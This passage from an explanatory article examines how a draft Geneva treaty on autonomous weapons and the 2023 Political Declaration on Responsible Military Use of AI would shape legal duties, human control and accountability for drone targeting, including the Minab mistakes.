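If a state accepted the December draft as a treaty, an officer who sent drones to search 400 square kilometres of farmland for armoured vehicles would need to show that a person had made the legal assessment and that somebody had set limits on the search. The drones would need a way to deactivate in time, or to destroy or disable themselves if they had no radio link. Well-run armed forces already do much of this. The Pentagon's directive, for example, requires training and realistic tests.

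The draft sets no maximum area or search time, so the officer could still argue that 400 square kilometres was reasonable. But a judge could ask how she anticipated the effects over such an area, and the earlier estimate of two mistaken identifications would be hard to defend. She would be in an even weaker position if she had made no estimate. Under the draft, the judge would no longer have to work out from general principles whether she should have limited the search.

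The draft uses "should" for most of the practical measures, including training and limits on use. A treaty that kept this wording would leave them as recommendations. Canada told the group in September that it did not regard the measures on control as cumulative obligations, while the Red Cross insisted that all of them were necessary. Negotiators would have to settle this disagreement before an officer could know whether omitting one limit broke the law.

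The treaty would not by itself make careless deployment a crime, so prosecutors would still need to prove the state of mind that their own criminal law requires. Definite duties in the treaty could help civil claimants in countries whose courts apply treaties directly. British judges would normally need an act of parliament before applying the treaty, and American judges would probably dismiss a foreign family's claim for the reasons they have given in other cases.

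### The 2023 Political Declaration

The voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers the decision-support systems that the Geneva text leaves out. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Britain and Germany but not China or Russia.

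The declaration applies to military AI in general and also refers to a responsible human chain of command. It says senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, and staff should be able to audit how engineers built a system. Users should be trained well enough to understand the system's limits and avoid automation bias, and armed forces should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

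These commitments fit the mistakes at Minab much better than the Geneva elements do, because some staff reportedly expected Maven to detect old information. But the declaration is not legally binding, so a family could not sue over a breach, and no outside body checks whether states keep their commitments. A legislature could still use the declaration to ask the defence minister which senior official oversees each targeting program and when that official last saw an audit. It could also write the same duties into national law without waiting for agreement in Geneva.
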